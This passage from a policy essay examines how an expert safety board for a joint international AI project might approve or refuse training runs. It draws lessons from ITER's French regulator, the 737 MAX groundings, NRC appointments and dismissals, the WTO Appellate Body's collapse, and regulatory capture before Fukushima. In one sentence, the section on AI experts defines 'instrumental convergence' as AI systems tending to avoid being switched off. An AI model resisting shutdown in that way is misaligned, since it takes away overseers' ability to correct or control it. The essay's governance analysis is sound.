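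The project lifted that sector out in 2023. It had found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which keep heat away from the magnets, and could repair the pipes only by taking the module apart. "We have no other solution but to remove it," Pietro Barabaschi, the new director-general, said in World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. In its report on 2022, ASN wrote that inspections had revealed "a lack of safety culture" in how the project handled some manufacturing defects, including the misshapen sectors.

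The project had found both defects itself. The hold kept it from welding the sectors together before it had dealt with the defects, and separating welded sectors would have been far harder than lifting out a loose one. The refusal was probably not the main cause of ITER's long delay. According to the ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), the project had known since October 2020 that it would miss its 2025 target for starting the machine. The organization blamed the pandemic, parts that were harder to make than expected, poor quality and optimistic planning. Under the new schedule, research starts in 2034, and operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for the main experiments, starts in 2039, four years later than planned.

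The new schedule also changed the safety case. The project admitted that it could not prove the machine safe for its whole life until it had results from the early experiments, so it proposed to prove each phase safe in turn. ASN did not object but warned of "a significant industrial risk", since the members might pay for one phase and then be unable to show that the next was safe.

Barabaschi (2025), in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, describes long efforts to regain the regulator's trust. ITER has to submit two files before it may weld. It had delivered the one on radiation and the reactor's supports and planned to deliver the one on the vessel in 2026. In April 2026 the regulator, renamed ASNR after merging with its technical institute, exempted the vessel from rules on pressure equipment. Engineers had written those rules for ordinary reactors, where pressure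 is the main load, but magnetic forces matter far more in ITER (Nuclear News, *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation*, 2026). ASNR still oversees the vessel's design and manufacture. At the *38th ITER Council Meeting* (ITER Organization, 2026) in June, the members welcomed the exemption because it would save time and money.

Workers placed the seventh of the nine modules on 25 and 26 November 2026, as Voltgrid News reported in *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The project now plans to weld all nine sectors at once, after the last two arrive in 2027. ASNR repeated in its report on 2025 that the welding could begin only with its authorisation. So the hold has not stopped all work, and the project has used the time to repair the parts and move most of them into place.

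### A regulator that belonged to the host

ASN was an arm of the French state, not a safety board that ITER's members had set up. The members did not choose its leaders or vote on its decision, and their council could not overrule it. France had been regulating reactors for decades, so ASN already had inspectors, technical experts and courts to back it. A new board inside the project would have had to build all of this while judging its first case.

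Few countries could do the same for AI. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a dangerous general-purpose model be withdrawn from the market, but nobody needs a licence to train one. A treaty clause like Article 14 would therefore have little effect unless the host first passes a law about training runs and hires people who can judge them.

A host country may also have less reason to be strict with an AI project than with ITER. Radiation from ITER would reach people in Provence first, which gives a French regulator a strong reason to be strict. A dangerous AI model might do most of its harm outside the host country, which would still get the jobs and prestige. If the computers were in several countries, as in Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", several national regulators would oversee one project, and the council could move a run to the site with the most lenient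 regulator.

A charter could borrow from ITER by requiring the project to obey the host's safety law and waive any immunity that stood in the way. To avoid relying wholly on the host, it could also give the project's own board the power to refuse permission. The board would apply the same standard at every site, and the host would provide inspectors and courts that the council does not control.

### Three days in March 2019

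Several national regulators assess the same aircraft model. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia and killed 189. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design, relying heavily on Boeing's own engineers. The FAA was one of the last major authorities to ground the aircraft.

| Date | What the authorities did |
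|---|---|
| 11 March | China orders its airlines to stop flying the aircraft, and Indonesia follows. The FAA tells other countries that it still considers the aircraft airworthy. |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and others close their airspace to it. In the evening the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspends all its flights in Europe. The FAA says it has no basis for a grounding. |
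| 13 March | Canada grounds it, citing new satellite data that suggest a link between the crashes. A few hours later the United States does too. |

On 11 March nobody knew why the second aircraft had crashed. China stopped flights until someone could explain the two similar accidents, in effect applying an approval rule. The FAA wanted evidence of a shared fault before it acted, which was in effect an objection rule.

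After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a repair, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The public did not know about this estimate at the time. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A regulator can have a numerical estimate of a risk, which an AI board would probably lack, and still not stop the activity.

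In April 2019 the European regulator, EASA, told the FAA that it would carry out its own, broader review of the Boeing 737 MAX and approve the design changes itself. It also wanted to be satisfied that investigators understood the accidents and that pilots had enough training. Its pilots made their own test flights in September 2020. The FAA let the aircraft return on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later with some conditions of its own, such as allowing crews to silence a misleading stall warning and temporarily banning certain high-precision landings. Chinese airlines did not resume flights until January 2023.

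EASA's own tests gave it a chance to find faults that the FAA had missed. A joint AI project that needs consent from both a board and a council could likewise let some members run their own tests on a model before the council votes.

### What EASA and ICAO can decide

EASA is aviation's closest equivalent to an expert board that several governments share. It certifies aircraft designs itself for the 27 countries of the European Union and four neighbours, and it can order changes to an aircraft or ground it in all 31 countries. The executive director takes these decisions without a vote of the member states and may not accept instructions from any government. A company can appeal, first to an appeal board and then to the EU's courts, but the aircraft normally stays grounded during the appeal.

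EASA drafts the binding rules that it applies, but the European Commission adopts them after consulting the member states. National authorities still license pilots and supervise most airlines. Politicians therefore set general standards and experts decide individual cases, as suggested earlier for a joint AI project. The arrangement works because EU law binds the member states and their own courts enforce it. A joint AI project with members outside the European Union would have no such courts unless its treaty created them.

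The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, cannot ground aircraft. The Chicago Convention of 1944 gives each state full control of its own airspace and makes the country where an aircraft is registered responsible for certifying that it is fit to fly. ICAO sets minimum standards and audits how well states apply them. The standards are not strictly binding, because a state can notify ICAO that it does things differently. The worldwide grounding of the 737 MAX resulted from dozens of national decisions.

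Those decisions worked because an aircraft needs a country's permission to enter its airspace. By the morning of 13 March, an American airline could still have flown the 737 MAX at home, but it had few places to take it abroad. An AI model needs no such permission, so a member state could keep the project's model out of its own ministries and hospitals but could not protect its citizens from a model that another member had released. Separate national refusals would therefore be a much weaker safeguard for AI.

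### Do nuclear regulators stop too much?

Many critics of the NRC have the opposite worry, that it has stifled a safe industry. The strongest evidence is how little the United States has built. According to Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, 133 of the civilian reactors authorised for construction between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Applying is also slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million preparing its first design for certification, and the NRC took about six years to finish the process.

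Caution can cost lives too. The climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. A large reactor produces nearly 9 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If coal power kills 25 people per terawatt-hour, roughly the figure that researchers estimated for Europe in 2007, then replacing one such reactor with coal for a year costs about

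25 × 9 = 225 lives.

The figure would be much lower for modern coal plants or gas. But a regulator accountable only for reactor accidents has little reason to consider these deaths.

Defenders of the NRC reply that it has approved many reactors that nobody built. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed fourteen new reactors at eight sites. Companies finished only the two at Vogtle, which cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. They abandoned two more in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion. The other ten never got beyond planning, mostly because gas was cheap and the risk of overruns was high.

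Regulation helped to cause the overruns, as critics argue. A 2009 rule about aircraft crashes, for example, forced changes to the building that surrounds the reactor in the Vogtle design. But in 2020 Eash-Gates and colleagues studied five decades of American construction costs and found that safety rules explained only part of the increase. Over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as supervising workers. France and Finland have different regulators, and their newest reactors each took more than a decade longer than planned. The NRC is probably slower and more expensive than it needs to be, but speeding it up would not by itself have produced many more reactors.

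Congress acted on the criticism in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed 88 to 2. The Act cut fees for companies with advanced designs and set a 25-month deadline for some applications at existing nuclear sites. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. The new statement, from January 2025, describes protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

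The executive order went further, setting an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and giving the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. It also asked the agency to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm. A few weeks later the president dismissed one of the commissioners. The staff's reviews did speed up. In December 2025 the staff finished the safety evaluation of TerraPower's proposed reactor in Wyoming, well ahead of the original schedule. The faster reviews may still have been careful, but it will take years of operation to learn whether they missed anything.

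Another order that Trump signed the same day let the Department of Energy, instead of the NRC, authorise test reactors built by private companies. It aimed to have three running by 4 July 2026. The department also promotes nuclear power, so the order partly undid Congress's 1974 separation of promotion from regulation. It also supports Alter's finding that governments more often reassign a task than abolish the body that annoys them.

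A joint AI project should make the losses from refusing a run visible before its members lose patience. The charter could have the board publish how long each review took and what it was waiting for. Someone outside the board could estimate what was lost through each delay, including treatments that arrived late. A deadline for the board's decision would also help, but the charter should state that a run does not begin just because the deadline has passed. ASN, the French nuclear regulator, had such a deadline for the ITER fusion project, and the hold stayed in place after it passed.

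### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aviation regulators learn from accidents. Suppose that a type of aircraft normally has one fatal crash in five million flights and has so far made half a million. The expected number of crashes is 0.1, and the chance of two or more is

1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.005,

or about one in 200. Two crashes are therefore strong evidence that something is wrong with the type, even before anyone has found the fault. An AI board can learn this way from small failures but not from the catastrophes it exists to prevent, because it cannot wait for the first one.

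Regulators also benefit from overseeing many similar units. Airlines were flying nearly 400 of the 737 MAX when it was grounded, and what investigators learned from two crashes applied to all of them. Copies of an AI model are even more alike than aircraft, so aviation is a fairly good guide to overseeing a model in use. A board could collect incident reports from every user and withdraw the model everywhere at once, if it knew where all the copies were. A board overseeing the first training run at a new scale would have no similar units to learn from.

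Nuclear and aviation regulators can usually compare a design with detailed standards for steel, welds or software. When no standards fit the design, they may apply the wrong ones, as France did for years with ITER's vessel. Nuclear News describes American and British efforts to write suitable rules for fusion before applications arrive. AI boards have even fewer standards to apply than fusion regulators do.

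ITER resembles a frontier training run in three ways: it is the first machine of its size, it has no accident record, and its regulator, ASN, lacked suitable standards. ASN identified the step after which mistakes would be hard to correct and withheld permission until the project could answer specific questions. It did not need to know how likely an accident was to do this. An AI board could do the same before pre-training.

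But delay harmed ITER less than it would harm most AI projects. An unfinished fusion reactor with no fuel in it endangers nobody outside the site, so the project could spend years on repairs. ITER's members also include China, Russia and the United States, so a pause did not let a rival power get ahead. In a project like EFAI, every month of a similar hold would hurt the members. They would also face the risk that ASN described to ITER's members, since they might pay for a model that the board never lets them use.

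## Appointing the board and protecting its members

ITER's members had no say in who led the French regulator that stopped them. But governments that create an expert board for a joint AI project will have to choose the people who may later refuse them permission. The charter must specify who nominates and confirms these people, what they must know, how long they serve, who can remove them, and what happens when a seat stays empty. Existing bodies differ widely on these points.

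| Body | Seats | Who chooses the members | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | 5 | The president, with the Senate's consent | 5 years, renewable |
| US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) | 5 | The president, with the Senate's consent | 5 years, rarely renewable |
| Executive Board of the European Central Bank (ECB) | 6 | Leaders of the euro countries, by weighted majority | 8 years, not renewable |
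| Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | 7 | All WTO members, by consensus | 4 years, renewable once |
| Scientific panel under the EU AI Act | Up to 60 | The European Commission | 2 years, renewable |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | 3 years |

The two AI panels only give advice. The EU panel can alert the Commission to dangerous models, and the UN panel publishes scientific assessments. Even so, the United States opposed the list of UN panel members that the General Assembly approved in February 2026. Governments would probably fight much harder over seats on a board that could stop a training run.

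### Who nominates and who confirms

No more than three of the NRC's five commissioners may belong to the same party, but the law requires no particular qualification for the job. The DNFSB, which advises on safety at American nuclear weapons plants, has the same party limit but stricter rules on who can serve. Under the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*, its members must be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety". They may not work for the Department of Energy, which runs the plants, or have significant financial ties to the department or its contractors.

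The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates for the DNFSB to assist the president, who may ignore it. Congress gave the academy more power over appointments to the board that reviews plans for nuclear waste. The section of the U.S. Code on the *Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board* required the academy to nominate at least 22 people and the president to choose all 11 members from among them.

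Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the NRC and the DNFSB as models for appointing an AI board. She also wants the experts to have votes, unlike the scientists who advised the American government on the atomic bomb. In 1945 a panel of four eminent physicists advised the Interim Committee, which advised the president, but the physicists were not members of the committee. The panel also did not represent its field very well, since many scientists in the Manhattan Project disagreed with it about using the bomb against Japan.

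A joint project could ask the science academies of its member states for a list of twice as many candidates as there are vacancies on the board. The council could choose only from this list, by a two-thirds majority. Governments would have a choice, but they could not appoint a loyal official whom nobody in the field respects.

### How quickly a board changes hands

Suppose a board has five seats, its members serve five-year terms, and one term ends each year. Whoever controls appointments can fill three seats, a majority, within three years. If the board has nine seats and nine-year terms, still with one ending each year, filling a majority takes five years. In general, if *n* is odd and one seat opens each year, filling a majority of *n* seats takes (*n* + 1)/2 years.

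A supermajority rule changes these figures. It takes longer to appoint enough people to approve a run, but less time to appoint enough to block one:

| What the new appointees can do alone | Five seats, five-year terms | Nine seats, nine-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a run by simple majority | 3 years | 5 years |
| Approve a run that needs 4 of 5 votes, or 7 of 9 | 4 years | 7 years |
| Block a run that needs 4 of 5 votes, or 7 of 9 | 2 years | 3 years |

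These figures assume that everyone serves a full term and that new members vote the way their appointers want. Resignations would shorten the times. An American president could gain a majority on the smaller board in one four-year term, but would need a second to do so on the larger board.

Long terms have a particular drawback in AI because members' knowledge can become outdated. Someone who began a nine-year term in December 2017 would have served until December 2026, but the government would have chosen them before OpenAI released its first GPT model. A board with long terms therefore needs staff with more recent knowledge.

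Renewable terms let governments reward or punish members for their decisions. Jeff Baran, an NRC commissioner whom critics considered too hostile to new reactor designs, had to leave in June 2023 because the Senate had not confirmed him for another term. His seat then stayed empty for about eighteen months. The ECB avoids this problem by giving each member of its Executive Board a single eight-year term. An AI board should probably do the same, even though it would lose some good members.

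The first members need terms of different lengths, or every seat will fall vacant at once. The first DNFSB members received terms of one to five years, and the first members of the ECB's Executive Board received four to eight.

### Giving each member state a seat

Splitting the nominations among member states makes it harder for a group of governments to take over the board. Consider a project with nine member states and a nine-seat board with nine-year terms, one ending each year. If the council fills every vacancy by simple majority, five governments that want to hurry the project can gain control of the board in five years. If each state instead nominates one member, those five governments have a majority only after all five of their own seats have fallen vacant.

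Suppose that the seats fall vacant in random order, one a year. If *m* governments want to hurry, the average time until they have filled five seats is

5 × 10 / (*m* + 1) years.

This is about 8.3 years for five governments, 7.1 for six and 5 for all nine. But a state that pays for half the project will want more than one of the nine seats, and with four it would need only one ally.

The greater danger is that the governments will nominate people with scientific degrees who act as national delegates. In 2005 the legal scholars Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found strong evidence that judges of the International Court of Justice favour the states that appoint them. If nine board members vote as their governments wish, the board duplicates the governments' council, and requiring its consent as well adds almost no protection.

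Even non-renewable terms do not keep national interests out. When Mario Draghi became president of the ECB in 2011, its Executive Board had two Italians and no French member. France pressed the other Italian, Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, to leave. His term ran until 2013 and no government could dismiss him, but he resigned at the end of 2011 and a Frenchman joined the board.

Governments accept findings more readily when they have helped to produce them. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, describe how 195 governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. This makes the findings politically acceptable, but a full cycle takes five to seven years, and critics say that compromise has made some predictions too optimistic. Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single body could provide both political acceptance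 and fast, independent science on AI, so they recommended one report with heavy government involvement and another led by scientists. Governments can already represent their interests on a joint project's council, so the project has little reason to let them do so on the board as well.

If the member states insist on nominating board members, the charter can at least have someone else check their candidates. EU governments nominate judges to the Court of Justice, but since 2010 a panel made up mostly of senior judges has assessed whether each candidate is suitable. Its opinions are not binding, but governments have dropped the candidates it rejected. An AI project could make such a panel's opinions binding and bar each state from filling its seat with one of its own nationals.

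### How the WTO lost its appeal judges

The United States shut down the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking appointments, without dismissing anyone. Its seven trade experts heard appeals in disputes between governments, with three assigned to each case. The WTO's members appointed them by consensus, so any one government could prevent an appointment.

In 2016 the Obama administration refused Seung Wha Chang of South Korea a second term on the WTO's Appellate Body because it objected to the reasoning in several of his cases. The Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017. As terms ended and one member resigned, the number of members fell from seven to four by the end of 2017 and to three in October 2018. Two more terms ended on 10 December 2019. The last member could not hear new appeals alone, and her term ended a year later.

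A government that loses a World Trade Organization case can now avoid a binding ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, whose seats are all empty. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute appeals process among themselves in 2020, but the United States has not joined. About 130 WTO members have repeatedly asked to start filling the seats, and the United States has refused each time.

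The United States justified its refusal by arguing that the Appellate Body had invented obligations that governments never accepted, missed its 90-day deadline for decisions and let members finish cases after their terms had ended. Earlier administrations had made some of the same complaints. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted changes to address the complaints, but the United States considered the changes inadequate. The WTO's members can correct a reading of the rules by a three-quarters vote, but they have never done so. A government that sees no practical way to reverse a board's decisions has more reason to attack its appointments.

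The consensus rule would be the worst part of this arrangement for an AI board. If each of nine member states had an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting to any candidate, the rule would reject 37 per cent of candidates. A rule requiring six of the nine to agree would reject fewer than one in 1,000, and would also prevent a single government from blocking every candidate.

### When seats stay empty

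The DNFSB declined in a similar way, although mostly through neglect. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the board last had five members in 2017. It lacked a quorum of three from October 2023 to July 2024, and lost it again in January 2025. The two members then serving had each waited more than a year after nomination to be confirmed. Because a term starts when the previous one ends, even if the seat is empty, the newest member took office with about three years left of a five-year term.

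Longer terms would make such delays less harmful. If each seat took two years to fill on a five-seat board with staggered five-year terms, two seats would always be empty, and all three remaining members would have to attend to make a quorum. On a nine-seat board with staggered nine-year terms, the same delay would leave seven members in office.

Congress made the shortage worse by limiting when members can stay past the end of their terms. They could once stay until a successor arrived. After outside reviewers blamed quarrels among the members for the board's poor performance, Congress restricted this to cases where a departure would leave the board without a quorum. GAO says the change was meant to ensure turnover. The president must nominate a successor within 180 days or explain the delay to a Senate committee, but the law sets no penalty for doing neither.

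An emergency rule also lets the chair issue recommendations without a quorum for up to a year if another member agrees. This rule could not help after 18 October 2025, when the acting chairman's term ended and only one member remained, as Shetty (2025) reported in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. The board still had only one member in August 2026, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), which blames administrations of both parties.

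Board officials had told GAO that the Department of Energy might take a depleted board less seriously. The department replied that the vacancies did not affect its daily dealings with the board. By November 2026, the department was refusing the board's requests for information and access, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). The association is a critic of the department, and the vacancies may not have caused the refusals, but a board with one member is in a weak position to contest them.

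Who benefits from a vacancy depends on the board's powers. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) only advises, so the plants it oversees can keep operating without it. If an AI project needed its board's approval to continue, it would have to stop when the board had too few members to approve it. If approval took four votes on a five-seat board, two vacancies would be enough to stop the project. Member states that wanted to end the project could then block appointments, while the others would be tempted to bypass the board.

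The charter can remove both temptations by filling seats automatically. If the council did not choose anyone within ninety days, the first person on the academies' list would take the seat. The outgoing member would stay until the seat was filled. A government that disliked the first person on the list would have a reason to agree on someone else before the deadline.

### Dismissing a commissioner

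On 13 June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), effective immediately, in a message signed by a White House personnel official, as Behr (2025) reported in *White House fires NRC commissioner*. Hanson was the first commissioner a president had dismissed since the agency began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

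Trump had nominated Hanson, a Democrat, in 2020. President Biden made him chairman in 2021, and his latest term was due to end in 2029. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, and Hanson said Trump had given no cause. A White House spokesperson answered that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety*, 2025). Two Democrats and two Republicans remained on the commission.

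It is hard to tell how Hanson's dismissal affected nuclear safety. In a September 2026 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations that the NRC was revising. One proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". But Trump had ordered the revisions before he dismissed Hanson, who would have had only one vote in five. The larger effect may be on the remaining commissioners, who know they could also be dismissed.

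A year later the U.S. Supreme Court decided a similar case, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. By law, she could be removed only on the same three grounds. On 29 June the Court held, by six votes to three, that this protection was unconstitutional, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on which independent agencies had relied.

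Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that because the Constitution gives executive power to one president, people who use that power on the president's behalf must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. If an agency's leaders answer to nobody, voters do not know whom to blame. This is the strictest form of the democratic case for government control. Under it, a president cannot make a binding promise by appointing someone whom a later president cannot dismiss.

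The court left open whether Congress may protect officials who exercise no executive power, and it suggested that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, might be different because of its history. On the same day, it declined to let Trump remove a member of the Federal Reserve's board (the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

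Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, expected dozens of commissions, including the NRC, to lose their independence. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, asked law professors about the commission that regulates electricity and gas markets. Joel Eisen thought no legal doctrine now prevented a president from removing its members, while Ari Peskoe noted that the ruling had not explicitly ended their protection. The NRC issues licences and enforces rules, much as the Federal Trade Commission does, so NRC commissioners have probably lost their protection.

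The more power a board has, the less American law now seems to protect its members from dismissal. Congress might still be able to protect people who only investigate and advise, but it probably cannot protect members of a board that could refuse a training run, like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposed. A president could dismiss them the day they refused, however long their terms were.

The voting rule would still offer some protection. If approval takes four votes on a five-seat board, a president cannot get it just by dismissing opponents, but also needs willing replacements whom the Senate will confirm. If approval takes four-fifths of the members in office, a president could dismiss every opponent and let the rest approve the run. This is a good reason to count votes as a share of all seats, provided that vacancies fill automatically.

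### Removal in a joint project

A treaty could put the board outside any one country's government. Its members would then exercise the project's authority rather than the American president's, so the reasoning in *Slaughter* might not apply to them. No court has settled this, and the answer would be less clear if American law also had to give the board's orders legal force. The treaty should at least bar any government from recalling a member it nominated.

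The ECB has a tested rule for removing officials. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member of the Executive Board. It can do so only at the bank's request, and only for serious misconduct or because the member no longer meets the conditions for the job. The governors of national central banks, who also vote on interest rates, can appeal against their removal to the same court. In 2019 it annulled Latvia's suspension of its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of misconduct. A Latvian court later convicted him of bribery, so the rule can also protect someone who should be removed.

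An AI board could use a similar rule, with an independent tribunal in place of the court. The charter should list the grounds for removal, such as incapacity, serious misconduct or a hidden financial interest, and state that a vote on a safety case is never one of them. The tribunal could suspend a member on full pay while it examined the evidence.

Governments can also punish people they cannot dismiss. In June 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on four judges of the International Criminal Court over their decisions, freezing any assets they had in the country and barring Americans from doing business with them. The member states of an AI project should promise not to impose such sanctions on board members, and to let them enter the country where the project's computers are located.

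### Who counts as an AI expert

All these rules assume that people can recognise an expert. That is fairly easy in nuclear safety, where engineers have spent decades running and inspecting reactors. It is harder in AI, because the people who know most about how models work have not necessarily studied how those models might cause a catastrophe.

Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating a long list of publications as proof that someone can judge a frontier model. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, published by Severin Field in 2025, in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Only 21 per cent knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Yet 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Hastings-Woodhouse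 also mentions informal polling at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where many researchers did not know the term "artificial general intelligence".

The obvious remedy is to require board members to know about these risks, but that would also affect which opinions the board holds. In Field's survey, the people who knew least about ideas concerning these risks were also the least worried. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 100 candidates are very worried about AI and 60 are not, and that half of the worried candidates meet the requirement but only a tenth of the others do. That would leave 20 worried candidates and 6 others, raising the worried share from 40 to 77 per cent.

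Whether this is a bias depends on why knowledge and worry go together. Learning the arguments may make people worried, in which case the requirement favors better-informed candidates. Or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about the subject. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Governments may want a board more cautious than they are, for the reasons Rogoff gave about central bankers, but they should choose that openly rather than through a list of qualifications.

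A practical test would be fairer, since people who disagree about catastrophe can still find the same faults in a safety case. The selection panel could give candidates an old safety case with known faults and a week to find them, mark the answers without knowing who wrote them, and publish the test afterwards.

It is also difficult to find board members who are independent of the AI companies. The EU AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of every AI provider, but Pouget and colleagues point out that much of the latest information about frontier models belongs to the companies. A joint project may also hire many of the companies' researchers. For an American project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for board members in the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in independent groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI, and among people who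 test military technology. These groups are small, and a joint project would need similar people from several countries.

A strict ban on recent company employees would leave the board with outdated knowledge. Under a two-year waiting period, a former employee would join at least two years after last seeing a laboratory's unreleased models, which is a long time in AI. But a recent employee may still own shares that lose value when the board refuses a run, or gain value if the refusal holds back a competitor. The charter could require voting members to sell such shares and to have left the industry some time ago. Recent employees could join the board's technical staff and explain how the models work, but not vote on whether to approve them.

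## How boards are captured and how to notice

A board member who has sold all their AI company shares may still hope for a job in the project's laboratory, depend on the laboratory for information, or owe their seat to one powerful government. Good appointment rules make capture less likely but cannot rule it out, so member states also need to know how to recognise it.

### Stigler's theory and a reply

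In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves the industry's interests. Companies can use regulation to keep out competitors. Stigler noted that the agency regulating American airlines had not let any new major carrier start since 1938.

Stigler's explanation of capture was that a few companies with a lot to gain organise more easily than millions of people who each lose a little. Suppose a rule costs ten million households $5 a year each and earns five companies $10 million each. Each company has good reason to spend a million dollars lobbying for the rule, but no household has reason to spend an afternoon learning about it. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where trucks competed most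 with the railways, and looser where many farmers owned trucks.

A safety board for a joint AI project would face the same imbalance as regulators that set prices or license airlines. The people who gain from a training run are few and well organised, and they will be present when the board makes decisions. Everyone else bears a small risk of catastrophe, and most of them live outside the member states.

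The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss replied in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that people often allege capture without proving it. A rule that benefits an industry may benefit the public too, and a regulator that fails may simply have too few staff. Anyone who alleges capture should, in their view, do three things:

1. Say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute.
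2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation, from weak capture, which leaves regulation less useful than it should be but still better than none. If capture is usually weak, repairing captured agencies makes more sense than abolishing them, which is what most of Stigler's followers wanted.

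The test is about capture by industries. In a joint project, a member government may also capture the board, and the same three questions apply to that government.

### Jobs, budgets, shared opinions and powerful members

The most familiar route to capture is the "revolving door" between a regulator and the companies it regulates. Evidence on its effects is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US financial markets regulator who later joined law firms defending companies had, if anything, been tougher beforehand. The difference is likely because a law firm wants people who can build a strong case, whereas a patent applicant mostly wants patents. An AI laboratory might admire a reviewer who found a subtle fault, but perhaps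 not one who delayed its project by six months. The board's staff are more exposed to this pressure than its members, because they have longer careers ahead of them and write the analysis on which members vote.

Legislators can use a regulator's budget to put pressure on it. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici told the head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that he would cut the agency's budget by about a third unless it changed its approach to the industry, and he later described the meeting in a book as a success. The pressure can also be built into the funding. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return accepts target dates for its reviews. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before the target date were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, and the researchers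 corrected some figures but stood by their conclusion.

Regulators can be captured without threats or rewards. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak described "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or see often. He thought this had happened between American bank regulators and Wall Street before the 2008 crisis. Cultural capture is hard to prove because an official who has absorbed an industry's outlook looks just like one persuaded by good arguments. Members of an AI board and the builders they oversee may have studied under the same professors, and may all assume that the next model is worth building.

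Finally, one powerful member can sway an expert body without giving it an order. In 2017 the World Bank was preparing its annual ranking of business conditions while asking its member countries for more capital. China was a large shareholder, and its officials had complained about its ranking. A draft placed it 85th. According to a 2021 investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, staff then changed some of the data under pressure from the bank's leaders, and China came 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive at the time, denied having pressed staff to alter data.

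The host state of a joint project can also influence the board through access, because it normally decides who gets a visa or a security clearance. If it can revoke a clearance without giving reasons, it can keep a board member out of the data centre while the member formally stays in office.

### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Until 2012 Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between promoting nuclear power and regulating it, and some later joined power companies. Toru Ishida, a former head of the ministry's energy agency, became an adviser to the power company TEPCO in January 2011. Two months later a tsunami cut off power at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

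Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission on the Fukushima nuclear accident, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than 1,100 people. In July 2012 it concluded that the accident was "man-made" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. The regulator and the company had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulator neither made TEPCO act nor told the public.

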